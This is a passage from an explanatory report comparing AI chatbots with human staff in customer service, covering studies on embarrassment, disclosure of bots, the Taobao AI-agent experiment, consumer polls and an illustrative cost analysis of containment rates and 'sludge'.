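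Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether the shift occurred simply because shoppers who could browse noticed unfamiliar bottles. It remained when they left out French products or counted only short names, but disappeared among the most popular products, whose names regular buyers had probably learned to say. The data cannot show whether shoppers were embarrassed or wanted to avoid being misunderstood, but in either case the obstacle is having to speak to a clerk.

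The same team studied a pizza delivery restaurant that began taking orders through a website in 2009. Using data on 160,168 orders, they compared phone and web orders from the same households. Online, the average item had 3% more calories and about 14% more instructions, such as extra toppings or a different topping on each half. The website had no search function or recommendations. Customers did not order more items online, as they might have if the website were merely easier to use. When customers later went back to ordering by phone, their orders were simpler.

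A 3% rise in calories is small, and neither business used AI. The changes also complicate the case for automated service, because people who felt unobserved bought more alcohol and richer pizza, and Systembolaget's mandate is to limit the harm that alcohol does. Some of that 20% probably came from impulse buying and shorter waits, but people may sometimes be glad afterwards that a clerk's presence restrained them.

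Later experiments tested embarrassment directly. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, asked 98 students to collect a free sample from either a person or a robot, in separate rooms, and to say which product they had come for. Of the students who had to ask for the product they found most embarrassing (haemorrhoid cream, a sex toy or a chlamydia test), 75% chose the robot, compared with 32% of those collecting something ordinary, such as hand cream.

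Holthöwer and van Doorn also showed Facebook advertisements for advice on body fat to 11,815 British users. When the advertisement mentioned obesity, 1.26% clicked on the version with a robot adviser and 0.74% on the version with a human. When it mentioned fitness and diet, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. In another study, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy. Those who imagined having a sexually transmitted disease felt less judged by a robot pharmacist than by a human (2.77 against 4.10 out of 7) and were somewhat more willing to buy from the robot (5.48 against 5.15). For an ear infection, participants preferred the human, by twice that margin (5.94 against 5.24).

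*Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters*, by a separate team, similarly found in interviews and two laboratory experiments that service robots reduced the embarrassment people expected to feel.

The marketing scholars Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek tested chatbots in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. Jin describes some of them in Fast Company's *Why shoppers prefer chatbots for embarrassing purchases* (2025). In one, participants imagined choosing between an online pharmacy with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. More than 80% of those buying diarrhoea medicine chose the chatbot, compared with 9% of those buying hay fever medicine. In another, 1,500 people imagined buying diarrhoea pills and said how likely they were to ask for help. They were most willing to ask an obviously mechanical chatbot, less willing to ask one with a human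 name and photograph, and least willing to ask a person.

Holthöwer and van Doorn likewise found that people felt more judged by a very human-looking robot. Roddel (2025) reports in *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* that people who embarrass easily tend to assume an ambiguous chatbot is human, and may avoid it. A company that gives its bot a friendly face and a first name may therefore lose the advantage that made it attractive. However, most of these purchases were imaginary, and people may behave differently when they need the medicine.

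### Confiding in a machine

Embarrassment matters more in a clinic, where a patient who hides a symptom may go untreated. For *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked questions, nodded and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that a computer controlled her and others that a person in another room did. Separately, they varied whether a computer or a person was actually in control.

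The analysis covered 154 participants. It left out people who did not believe what they had been told and sessions in which the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed. People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged badly (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6) and tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or a computer was really in control affected neither score. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* quotes the later journal version, in which participants who believed they were talking to a computer also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

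So people were more at ease because they believed they were alone with a computer, though a person was listening to some of them. A company could similarly win customers' confidence with a chatbot and still let its staff read the conversations.

In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) tested the virtual interviewer with soldiers, who may hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress to protect their careers. They studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from a year in Afghanistan, but excluded five because of technical faults. Each soldier answered three questions about symptoms on an official form that goes on their military record, on an anonymous computer form, and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. The soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Lucas and colleagues think its sympathetic manner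 helped, since the anonymous form offered the same privacy.

The group was small, and every soldier met the interviewer after filling in the anonymous form, so some may have spoken more freely because they had already been asked. In a second, larger sample, the difference approached statistical significance but did not reach it. Neither team compared the virtual interviewer with a human one face to face, a comparison a clinic would want before replacing a nurse.

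Studies of current AI systems point the same way, though they cover interviews and emotional support, not shops or help lines. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an AI system said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, a study of the emotional support program Ash, reports that users whom shame or stigma had held back from seeking help found Ash more helpful than other users did. Among users who had been in therapy, those held back by shame or stigma were also more likely than others to rate Ash above therapy. The paper warns that the same comfort may lead people to rely on software instead of other people.

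### Biased staff and biased software

Staff do sometimes treat some people worse than others. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) emailed more than 19,000 public offices in the United States, including libraries, sheriffs' offices, job centres and school districts. They asked simple questions, such as what the opening hours were or how to register a child for school. Half the emails used names that suggested a Black sender, such as DeShawn Jackson, and half used names that suggested a white one, such as Greg Walsh.

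According to the 2015 working paper, offices answered 72% of the emails from white-sounding names. The response rate for Black-sounding names was almost 4 percentage points lower, and the replies were less cordial. The gap in response rates stayed much the same when the researchers gave every sender the same profession, so assumptions about the senders' jobs are unlikely to explain it. A program that replied to every question about library hours would remove that gap.

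Software can also discriminate. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with 720 prompts. They rewrote typical shoppers' questions in five other varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and added typing errors to some. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in those three varieties than to questions in standard American English.

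Much of the trouble came from leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When the researchers asked about a specific product with the verb in place ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases. When they left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases, or 69%.

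That gap is much wider than the one Giulietti and colleagues found, but it applies to one kind of sentence in one product, while theirs is an average over thousands of offices. Harvey and colleagues found the fault in Rufus with an ordinary Amazon account, and Amazon could correct it for every customer at once by training Rufus on the missing verb. For the offices, Vlassopoulos, quoted on the emails by IZA, a German labour-economics institute, suggests hiring a more diverse workforce, which takes years. But Amazon has to want to correct Rufus, and a shopper who gets a page of irrelevant jackets can't tell that somebody else got an answer.

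Some people who speak English as a second language may find software easier to talk to than a person. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, one said that human listeners show confusion or impatience when a speaker struggles, and that the bot did not.

### Would kinder staff do as well?

Critics can accept the evidence about embarrassment and still reply that the remedy for shame is kinder staff. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Across three experiments, between 63% and 76% chose the AI. In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to five minutes of text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6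 in the other, and the researchers told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive.

Before the conversations, participants expected a human to be more judgemental than an AI, by 1.32 points on the rating scale. Talking to a considerate stranger for a few minutes removed much of this fear, and participants who did so then rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgemental than they had before. Afterwards, 45.5% of those who had talked to a person said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI.

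But fear of judgement affects people's choices before the conversation starts. The students who collected haemorrhoid cream from a robot chose their room before meeting whoever was inside, so a kind assistant could not have changed their minds. Kinder staff will also not be enough for people who feel judged however staff behave. A chatbot user in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, for example, described feeling judged by real people "even though they're not judging".

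The same experiments weaken the case for replacing staff altogether. Participants rated the AI conversation above the human one only if they had chosen the AI, although it was equally empathetic towards everyone. People also preferred a human pharmacist when the problem was an ear infection. Together, these findings support offering a machine alongside a person.

Automated service may have drawbacks even for people who choose it freely. Shi, Fang and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people chat with ChatGPT every day for 28 days. When the conversations turned personal, participants' preferences shifted away from humans and towards AI. Customers who always choose the machine may never find out that the staff are kinder than they feared.

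### Where the two cases part

Evidence cannot settle whether it is good for customers to depend on a clerk's regard. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- When people complain about bots, do they dislike machines as such, or machines that fail to help and stand between them and someone who could?
- Does automated service solve problems for less money, or does it leave customers to do the work and call again?
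- Do short exchanges with staff matter enough that people become lonelier without them?
- Do people who get used to dealing with machines treat service workers worse?
- When an office automates, how many more people get help, and who can no longer get any?

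## Do customers object to machines or to bad service?

A customer angry at a bank's chatbot may have any of four complaints. The bot may have failed to resolve an unfamiliar $84 charge. The customer may think the bank installed the bot to save money at customers' expense, or may have asked for an employee and been unable to reach one. Or the bot may have handled the charge correctly, but the customer still wanted to talk to a person. Better software would address the first complaint and a working route to staff would address the third, but only a person would satisfy the fourth. Critics who would object even to an AI agent that resolved every contact correctly can therefore count on customers' support only if customers have that fourth complaint.

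### What people tell pollsters

Gartner's survey of customers in early 2026 also found that 87% thought companies using generative AI must offer a way to reach a person, and that 50% found service easier when companies used it. Someone can like a machine and still want the option of a person. Gartner also asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds. The most common answer was being able to switch to a human if necessary, which suggests that many of them fear getting stuck with a machine more than they dislike using one.

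Only 27% of customers told Gartner they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. Although 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest service contact if the company had provided one, only 7% had used one. Some of that gap must come from companies that had no chatbot to offer. Gartner's analyst Eric Keller attributes much of the rest to earlier bots that misunderstood people or made staff harder to reach. RetailWire's *Will Chatbots Ever Drive Customer Service Interactions?* (2023) reported similar figures from an earlier Gartner survey, in which 8% had used a chatbot in their latest contact and a quarter of those would use it again. Customers who used a chatbot at some stage of a billing dispute got it resolved only 17% of the time.

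Companies that sell customer service software, or advise on it, publish many more polls, and the wording of the questions strongly affects the answers. In *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*, Ballard presents a survey of 5,000 American consumers by Verint, which sells automated service. In that survey, 61% preferred a human agent, but 69% of those would switch to self-service if it could fully resolve their issue, leaving about 19% of all respondents who would still want a person. Gareiss, who runs the consultancy Metrigy, reports a survey of 503 consumers in which 84.7% preferred a human to an AI agent, and 80.1% still did when assured that the AI would resolve their issue.

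When the machine works, a fifth of customers still want a person in Verint's poll, and four fifths do in Metrigy's. Verint asked people whether they would switch, while Metrigy asked what they would prefer. Someone who prefers an employee but would accept a good machine would count as willing to switch in Verint's poll and as wanting a person in Metrigy's. The companies also have an interest in the answers, and Verint's blog post uses its result to argue for buying better AI.

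Polls by other sellers show the same mixture of annoyance and willingness. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service. More than half had tried to get round a chatbot, and 44% of those had yelled "human" or "person" on the phone. Yet about 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Twilio, another software company, found that 83% of Australians try to bypass AI agents, according to *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026). They spend an average of 101 seconds trying to reach a person, when the AI would have saved them 63 seconds. A third said they would prefer AI if it resolved their issue faster, but only a quarter said that AI agents fully resolve their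 queries most or all of the time.

The Pew Research Center, which does not sell service software, asked 5,119 American adults about AI in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 49% had used an AI chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, but only 16% expected AI to be good for society, while 40% expected it to be bad. Disapproval of AI may make people less patient with a company's bot, but most people aren't thinking of customer service when they disapprove. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 1% named customer service assistants.

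A more basic problem with polls is that people answer from memory, and they remember machines that failed. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people in two rounds to describe a recent service contact. Chatbots had resolved the problem for 34% to 42% of their users, and live agents for 79% to 87%. Chatbot users waited less but rated their satisfaction at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for live-agent users. Even people with no feelings about machines would prefer staff on that record. Testing whether customers also object to machines themselves requires comparisons in which the machine does the job about as well as the person.

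### Equal results, lower ratings

The best such comparison comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment there in August 2024, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that took over their standard requests, while they kept answering everything else. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. Standard requests, more than half of which were about payments, made up 5.8% of all chats.

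On standard requests, the AI shortened the average chat by about a sixth. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by day, but a similar rise was significant when they analysed it by hour. Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale.

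Monitoring software passed a chat to the supervising worker when a request went beyond what the AI could handle, or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues grouped the AI's chats by how they went, then matched each one with a chat handled by an unassisted worker in which the customer had a similar problem and sounded about equally frustrated and urgent in their first messages. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures by multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating, then dividing by the total for all four groups.

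| How the AI's chat went | Share of AI chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating | Share of the total fall in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | none detectable | −0.86 | 67% |
| Software passed on a technical problem | 44.1% | none detectable | none detectable | 1% |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +6.0 points | −0.93 | 18% |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 | 14% |

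About two thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the AI finished alone (62% when weighted by the number of rated chats). Customers in these chats were no more likely to return with the same problem than customers served by a person, and their chats took roughly half as long. Unsolved problems therefore do not seem to explain their lower ratings. Being unable to reach a person is also an unlikely explanation, because the software was meant to send frustrated customers to a worker.

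Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the AI communicated, but customers may also have noticed or suspected that they weren't dealing with a person. The experiment varied who answered but did not manipulate customers' beliefs about who it was, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI's clumsy manner from the effect of a person's absence. The workers also followed scripts, using decision trees with prepared responses from Taobao, yet their ratings were almost a point higher. That counts against the argument that customers lose nothing when software replaces a scripted employee.

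On Taobao, customers forgave the AI when it met a technical problem and passed them to a person. Those chats took about a fifth longer than fully human ones, but ratings and repeat contacts were the same, so having to start with a machine did not in itself lower ratings. Customers were less pleased with chats that the AI completed competently on its own.

The matching should have favoured the AI in the chats it finished alone. Those chats were going well enough that nobody intervened, whereas the matched human chats could include some that later went wrong, so the true penalty may be larger than 0.86. For frustrated customers, the selection works against the AI. Software picked out their chats because they had become annoyed, and annoyed customers give low ratings to anybody, so part of the 0.93 reflects the selection. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and a customer who gives up on a problem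 is not counted as a repeat contact. The AI was a 2024 system, and a more recent one might write better.

### Anger that arrives too late

The worst results came when software noticed a customer's frustration and called in a worker. Repeat contacts rose by 6 points, so these customers had a practical grievance as well as being frustrated. The transfers tended to come late in the chat, after the AI had repeatedly failed to help. The workers who took over put in less effort than those who took over after a technical transfer. They sent about nine messages instead of ten, asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, though their replies were just as sympathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers had decided the chat could not be rescued. The difference of one message is small and can explain only part of the poor results.

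Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, before most of the anger had built up. Repeat contacts were slightly less common after these chats than after fully human ones, but ratings were still half a point lower. Stepping in early seems to solve the customer's problem but leave some of the annoyance.

Customers who are already angry are hard for a bot to win back, and a friendly persona can make things worse. Crolic and colleagues (2022) found that angry customers were less satisfied when a chatbot seemed human, because its manner led them to expect more than it could do. Customers who were not angry did not react this way. Giving a complaints bot a name and a cheerful greeting will therefore probably annoy the people most likely to use it.

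Field experiments with other kinds of service AI also suggest that customers' reactions depend on how the contact is going. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran one in online chats, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. According to Wang and colleagues, AI help sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but did badly when a customer needed the company to make up for an earlier failure. *Voice-Based AI in Call Center Customer Service* examined a telecommunications company that replaced its phone menu with a voice system. Wang and colleagues report that complaints fell in some cases, but that demand for staff rose and outcomes worsened when the system failed to recognise what callers said. The change did not take a person off the call, so whatever displeased those callers was a failure of the machine.

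Ratings across all the chats on Taobao did not fall. Workers with an AI agent to supervise switched between customers less often, and the customers they served personally rated them 0.09 points higher. Standard requests were such a small share of the total that this gain was enough to cancel the loss among customers served by the AI. The customers who got a person had slightly better service because others got the machine.

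### The dislike of an extra stage

Customers can also avoid a bot that has never failed them, because they expect to go through it and then start again with an employee. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, the dislike of passing through one stage of service before reaching the stage that can help. They tested it by having people choose repeatedly between two ways of completing a simulated service request. A "live agent" had a queue but always solved the problem. A "chatbot" had no queue but might fail, in which case the participant had to queue for the agent. Participants had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so a bad choice could mean a longer wait.

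To work out the average time for each option, suppose the queue, the agent and the chatbot each take 20 seconds and the chatbot succeeds with probability *p*.

- Live agent: 20 + 20 = 40 seconds
- Chatbot: 20 + (1 − *p*) × (20 + 20) seconds

The researchers varied the chatbot's success rate, its speed and the queue after a failure across sets of 11 choices. A chatbot that succeeds half the time takes 40 seconds on average, and one that succeeds three times out of four takes 30. Someone who cared only about saving time would pick the chatbot about 5.5 times in each set.

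Kagan and colleagues removed features one at a time to see why people picked it less often. The simplest version had no labels or uncertainty. One option had a single stage of service and the other always had two, with the same average times as before. Participants chose the two-stage option only 4.47 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when waits were twice as long. People therefore dislike a process split into stages even when they know exactly how long it will take. Restoring the chance of failure made them choose the two-stage option even less often.

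The researchers then labeled the options "live agent" and "chatbot". The labels lowered the chatbot's share by 0 to 10 percentage points, and the effect was statistically reliable only when waits were long. When the chatbot was the faster option, its share was 10 to 70 points lower than if everyone had chosen to save time. Most of the reluctance to choose the chatbot was therefore present before participants were told it was a machine.

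In two smaller tests, the chatbot and the live agent worked identically and differed only in their labels and pictures, and about half of the participants chose the live agent. In the first test, 56 of 113 people chose the live agent for a longer session after trying each option for 20 seconds. In the second, where each option had a 50% chance of failing, 49 of 100 did.

The experiments have limits. Waiting 40 seconds for an invented request is very different from spending an hour on the phone about a lost wage payment, and in most versions the "live agent" was a series of prompts on a screen. When Kagan and colleagues had research assistants play the agent in a real chat, the bias against the chatbot grew slightly. Their participants also had no real company to resent, and they knew that an employee would take over if the chatbot failed, which real customers often don't know. Rules like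 *Rho-Bank*'s, under which an agent transfers a customer only after a fourth request, would give customers another reason to avoid the bot.

Two inexpensive changes made participants more willing to use a chatbot. Telling them the average total time for each option increased the chatbot's share by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, participants were more willing to use a chatbot that admitted it could not help than one that always proposed a solution, right or wrong. A third cause of reluctance is having to repeat oneself after a transfer. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) distinguishes a "cold" transfer, in which the customer has to start again with an employee, from a "warm" one, in which the employee already has the details. Customers prefer warm transfers, but chatbots typically cannot provide them.

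Neither experiment measures the harm of denying customers access to a person, because Taobao's customers and Kagan's participants could always reach one eventually. The evidence on blocked escalation consists of polls like Gartner's and the poor results of Taobao's late transfers. It is consistent with the idea that people hate being unable to reach a person, but none of these studies deliberately blocked access for some customers and not others, which would measure the harm.

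### What changes when customers know

Another way to test whether customers dislike machines is to keep the conversation the same and tell only some of them that they are talking to a bot. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Machines versus Humans*, with calls offering loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

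The bot was the same whether or not it was disclosed, so the whole fall comes from what customers believed about the caller. They rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which mixes an expectation of failure with a sense that no person was there. Luo and colleagues found that the fall was smaller when the bot identified itself late in the call and among customers with experience of AI. If experience softens the reaction, at least part of it was a guess about quality that people revised when they learned more.

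The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice bot calls drivers. Disclosing that the caller was a bot reduced the response rate by about 11%, a seventh of the drop Luo and colleagues found. People seem to put up with a machine more readily when they want something from the conversation. A driver may lose a job by hanging up on a dispatcher, but someone who hangs up on an unsolicited loan offer loses very little.

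Most service encounters are more like the driver's than the loan customer's, because the customer makes the contact and needs an answer. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an experiment on 20 websites for hotels, holiday rentals, furniture and beauty products. Between May and September 2026, the sites randomly offered visitors a chat with either their own staff or an AI sales agent called Javo, which introduced itself as an AI. Of the visitors who chose to write a message, 11.26% of those talking to Javo bought, booked or made a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those talking to staff. Average satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with the AI and 4.43 with staff.

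Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and many of the websites came from his network of clients. The trial was not registered and had no independent statistical review. Any such trial would also have a selection problem, because visitors who dislike bots can ignore a chat window that announces one, so the satisfaction scores leave out the people most likely to object. The results show that shoppers who are willing to talk to an openly artificial assistant can be as happy with it as others are with staff. The trial did not test what happens to a customer with a complaint who has no other option, and Javo handed over to a human when customers asked.

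Knowing that the other party was a machine led to a loss of four fifths in the first of the three experiments, a loss of about a tenth in the second, and no visible difference in the third. The experiments also moved from an unwanted sales call to a conversation that the customer started, so we cannot tell how much of the change in results reflects growing acceptance of machines.

### Suspicion of motive

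Disclosure may also hurt because of what customers infer about the company. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and colleagues (2023), which found that customers dislike service bots because they see them as a way for the company to cut costs at customers' expense. If so, people may resent even a bot that works well, because the company saves a wage while they get less attention for the same price.

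This kind of suspicion would help to explain why the two smaller tests by Kagan and colleagues, in which nobody was saving money by using a chatbot, found no bias against one that performed as well as a person. It would also explain some of the fall in ratings on Taobao, if customers realised that software was answering. But neither study measured what people thought of the company's motives, so we don't know how much suspicion contributed to either result.

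A direct test would give customers a reason for the company's use of AI and see whether they react better. Researchers at the University of Cologne registered such a study, *Justification for AI Use (2025)*, in November 2025. Some customers who receive fully automated calls would hear a different introduction from the standard neutral one. The registry lists the study as still in development.

Customers who suspect that a company installed a chatbot to save money are often right, and a reassuring message would not change that. Sharing the savings with them would be a more honest remedy. If they resent the company keeping the savings, they should mind automated service less when they pay less for it, just as many people accept a cheaper fare in exchange for checking themselves in. If they still mind, they object to something else.

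### The same words from a person

The clearest evidence that people value a human for being human comes from experiments on empathy. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In one, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. The researchers told some that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was. In fact an AI wrote every reply, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

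Participants who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathetic than those who thought AI had. The effect was moderate, at 0.34 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants also thought less of a supposedly human reply when they suspected, without being told, that AI had helped with it.

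Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment as a course project with a newer model and 272 participants. On average, people rated a reply 9.15 out of 10 when they thought it came from a human and 8.46 when they thought it came from an AI, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Both scores are high, so people found the machine's reply sympathetic, and the AI label reduced that only slightly. Zhao found no reliable effect of suspecting AI help, perhaps because the sample was small.

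This design rules out service failure as an explanation, since the words came from the same kind of system in both groups. It also rules out blocked escalation and, largely, suspicion of cost-cutting, since no company was trying to save money on the participant. The whole gap in these experiments therefore comes from the value people put on a human having written to them, or at least from their beliefs about what an AI can feel. This gap is much smaller than the 80% drop in loan sales, which suggests that most of that drop had other causes.

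The gap also depends on what kind of empathy people want. In Zhao's data, the label had no statistically reliable effect on whether people felt understood, but it did reduce their sense that the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. Rubin and colleagues likewise found the effect mainly in replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered immediately.

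These findings fit the argument from recognition better than they fit most service encounters. Someone disputing a credit card charge mainly needs the bank to understand the problem, and the label lowered scores on that measure only slightly. Someone reporting a death to a pension office may want the person who answers to care. But they may prefer a machine, as people buying something embarrassing tend to, so that they don't cry in front of a stranger. In the experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues, people rated a conversation with an AI above one with a human only if they had chosen the AI, so the same bot may please some callers and offend others.

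## Does automation solve problems more cheaply?

Companies usually replace service staff with AI to save money, and a conversation with a bot costs less than a phone call with an employee. Whether the company spends less overall depends on how many problems the bot solves and who deals with the rest. The containment rate, which is the share of conversations that never reach an employee, measures neither, so savings estimated from it are usually too high.

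### The cost of a contained contact

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's staff cost $6 per contact. It installs a bot that costs $0.50 per contact, answers everyone first and contains 60% of contacts, meaning they never reach staff. If every contained contact were a solved problem, the company would pay $0.50 for the bot on every contact and $6 for each of the 40% that reach staff. That averages $2.90 per contact, a saving of 52%.

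The real bill is higher. The contacts that the bot passes on take staff 30% longer than contacts used to, because the easy ones have gone, so each costs $7.80. The bot also resolves only 70% of the contacts it contains. Of the customers it fails, 80% come back and reach an employee, at the usual $6, and the rest give up. The average cost per contact is therefore:

0.50 + (0.40 × 7.80) + (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 6) = $4.48

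The company saves 25%, about half of what it expected. If the bot resolves only 40% of the contacts it contains, the 0.30 in the last term becomes 0.60 and the saving falls to 11%. Customers also lose time, assumed in the table to be worth $5 per unresolved contact.

| Cost per contact (illustrative) | Headline estimate | 70% of contained contacts resolved | 40% of contained contacts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
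| Bot | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Staff, for contacts the bot passes on | $2.40 | $3.12 | $3.12 |
| Staff, for customers who come back | $0 | $0.86 | $1.73 |
| **Company's total** | **$2.90** | **$4.48** | **$5.35** |
| Customers' lost time | not counted | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| **Company and customers together** | not counted | **$5.38** | **$7.15** |

In the last column, the company spends 11% less than it did with staff alone, but the company and its customers together pay 19% more. The company's accounts show only the saving. With these figures, the bot saves the company money if it resolves more than about 17% of the contacts it contains, but it has to resolve about 60% to leave the company and its customers better off together. Between those rates, the company gains while service gets worse.

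The example overstates how well staff perform by assuming that they always solve the problem. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of customers in the Taobao employee chats it studied contacted the company again about the same issue within three days. These cases were harder than average, because a chatbot had already failed to settle them, and the employees were fairly new. If every contact with an employee in the example had a 38% chance of leading to another, the saving in the middle column would rise from 25% to about 28%, because each contact the bot kept away from staff would save more. The example also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the bot, which matters more to a small company than to a large one.

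### Failure demand and sludge

The British management consultant John Seddon coined the term "failure demand" for contacts that arise only because an earlier contact failed to solve the problem or the organisation failed to do something it should have done. For example, a customer might call to ask why a refund has not arrived. Seddon contrasted this with "value demand", the requests an organisation exists to serve. In the banks and councils he studied, failure demand often made up a large share of all calls, and managers missed it because they counted every call as work done.

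A bot can make failure demand harder to see. Suppose a customer asks three times about a missing refund, and the bot replies each time that it is on its way. The company then records three contacts handled without staff, at a total cost of $1.50. Three calls to staff would have cost $18, which might have prompted somebody to find out why refunds were late. Seddon's remedy is to remove the cause of the calls. A company could look for causes in its bot's transcripts, which show what went wrong for thousands of customers, but it would have to read them for that purpose.

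Some friction is deliberate. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "sludge" for cases where an organisation makes it needlessly hard for people to get something they want or are owed. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission accusations that it enrolled people in its Prime subscription without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The commission said that Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

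In 2019, the marketing scholars Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu published a mathematical model of a company that sends complaints first to employees with little authority to pay compensation. Customers who want more have to escalate, and some decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The company can profit from this, though part of the gain comes from screening out false claims. An AI agent that cannot issue refunds would suit that first stage well. It can keep a customer talking for an hour at almost no cost, whereas a company that uses employees to wear customers down has to pay for their time.

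In the illustrative company, customers who give up cost nothing. If the bot still resolves 40% of contained contacts but only half of the customers it fails come back, instead of 80%, the company's cost falls from $5.35 to $4.70 and its saving doubles from 11% to 22%, even though the bot helps no more people. Outsiders can rarely prove that a company intended to make customers give up, but Rho-Bank's fourth-request rule would have that effect whatever its purpose. A manager with a containment target and no information about customers who gave up could adopt such a rule in good faith.

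### What AI saves when staff keep the customer

AI that assists employees while keeping them in the conversation can also cut costs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support workers at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

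Workers with the AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained more than that, apparently because the assistant had learned from the best workers' chats and passed on what they did. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) adds that customers' messages became more positive and fewer workers quit. Lower turnover saves money in a trade that loses so many of its staff. The most experienced workers gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

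If labour were the whole cost of a contact, a 15% rise in output would cut the illustrative company's cost per contact from $6 to $5.22, a saving of 13%. That is slightly more than the company saves with a bot that resolves 40% of contained contacts, and it leaves no customer stuck with a machine. A bot that resolves 70% of them saves nearly twice as much.

Ni and colleagues found much smaller gains at Alibaba, in a randomised trial with 5,940 employees who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to the assistant cut the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, because this step took about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Ratings rose by 0.04 points out of 5.

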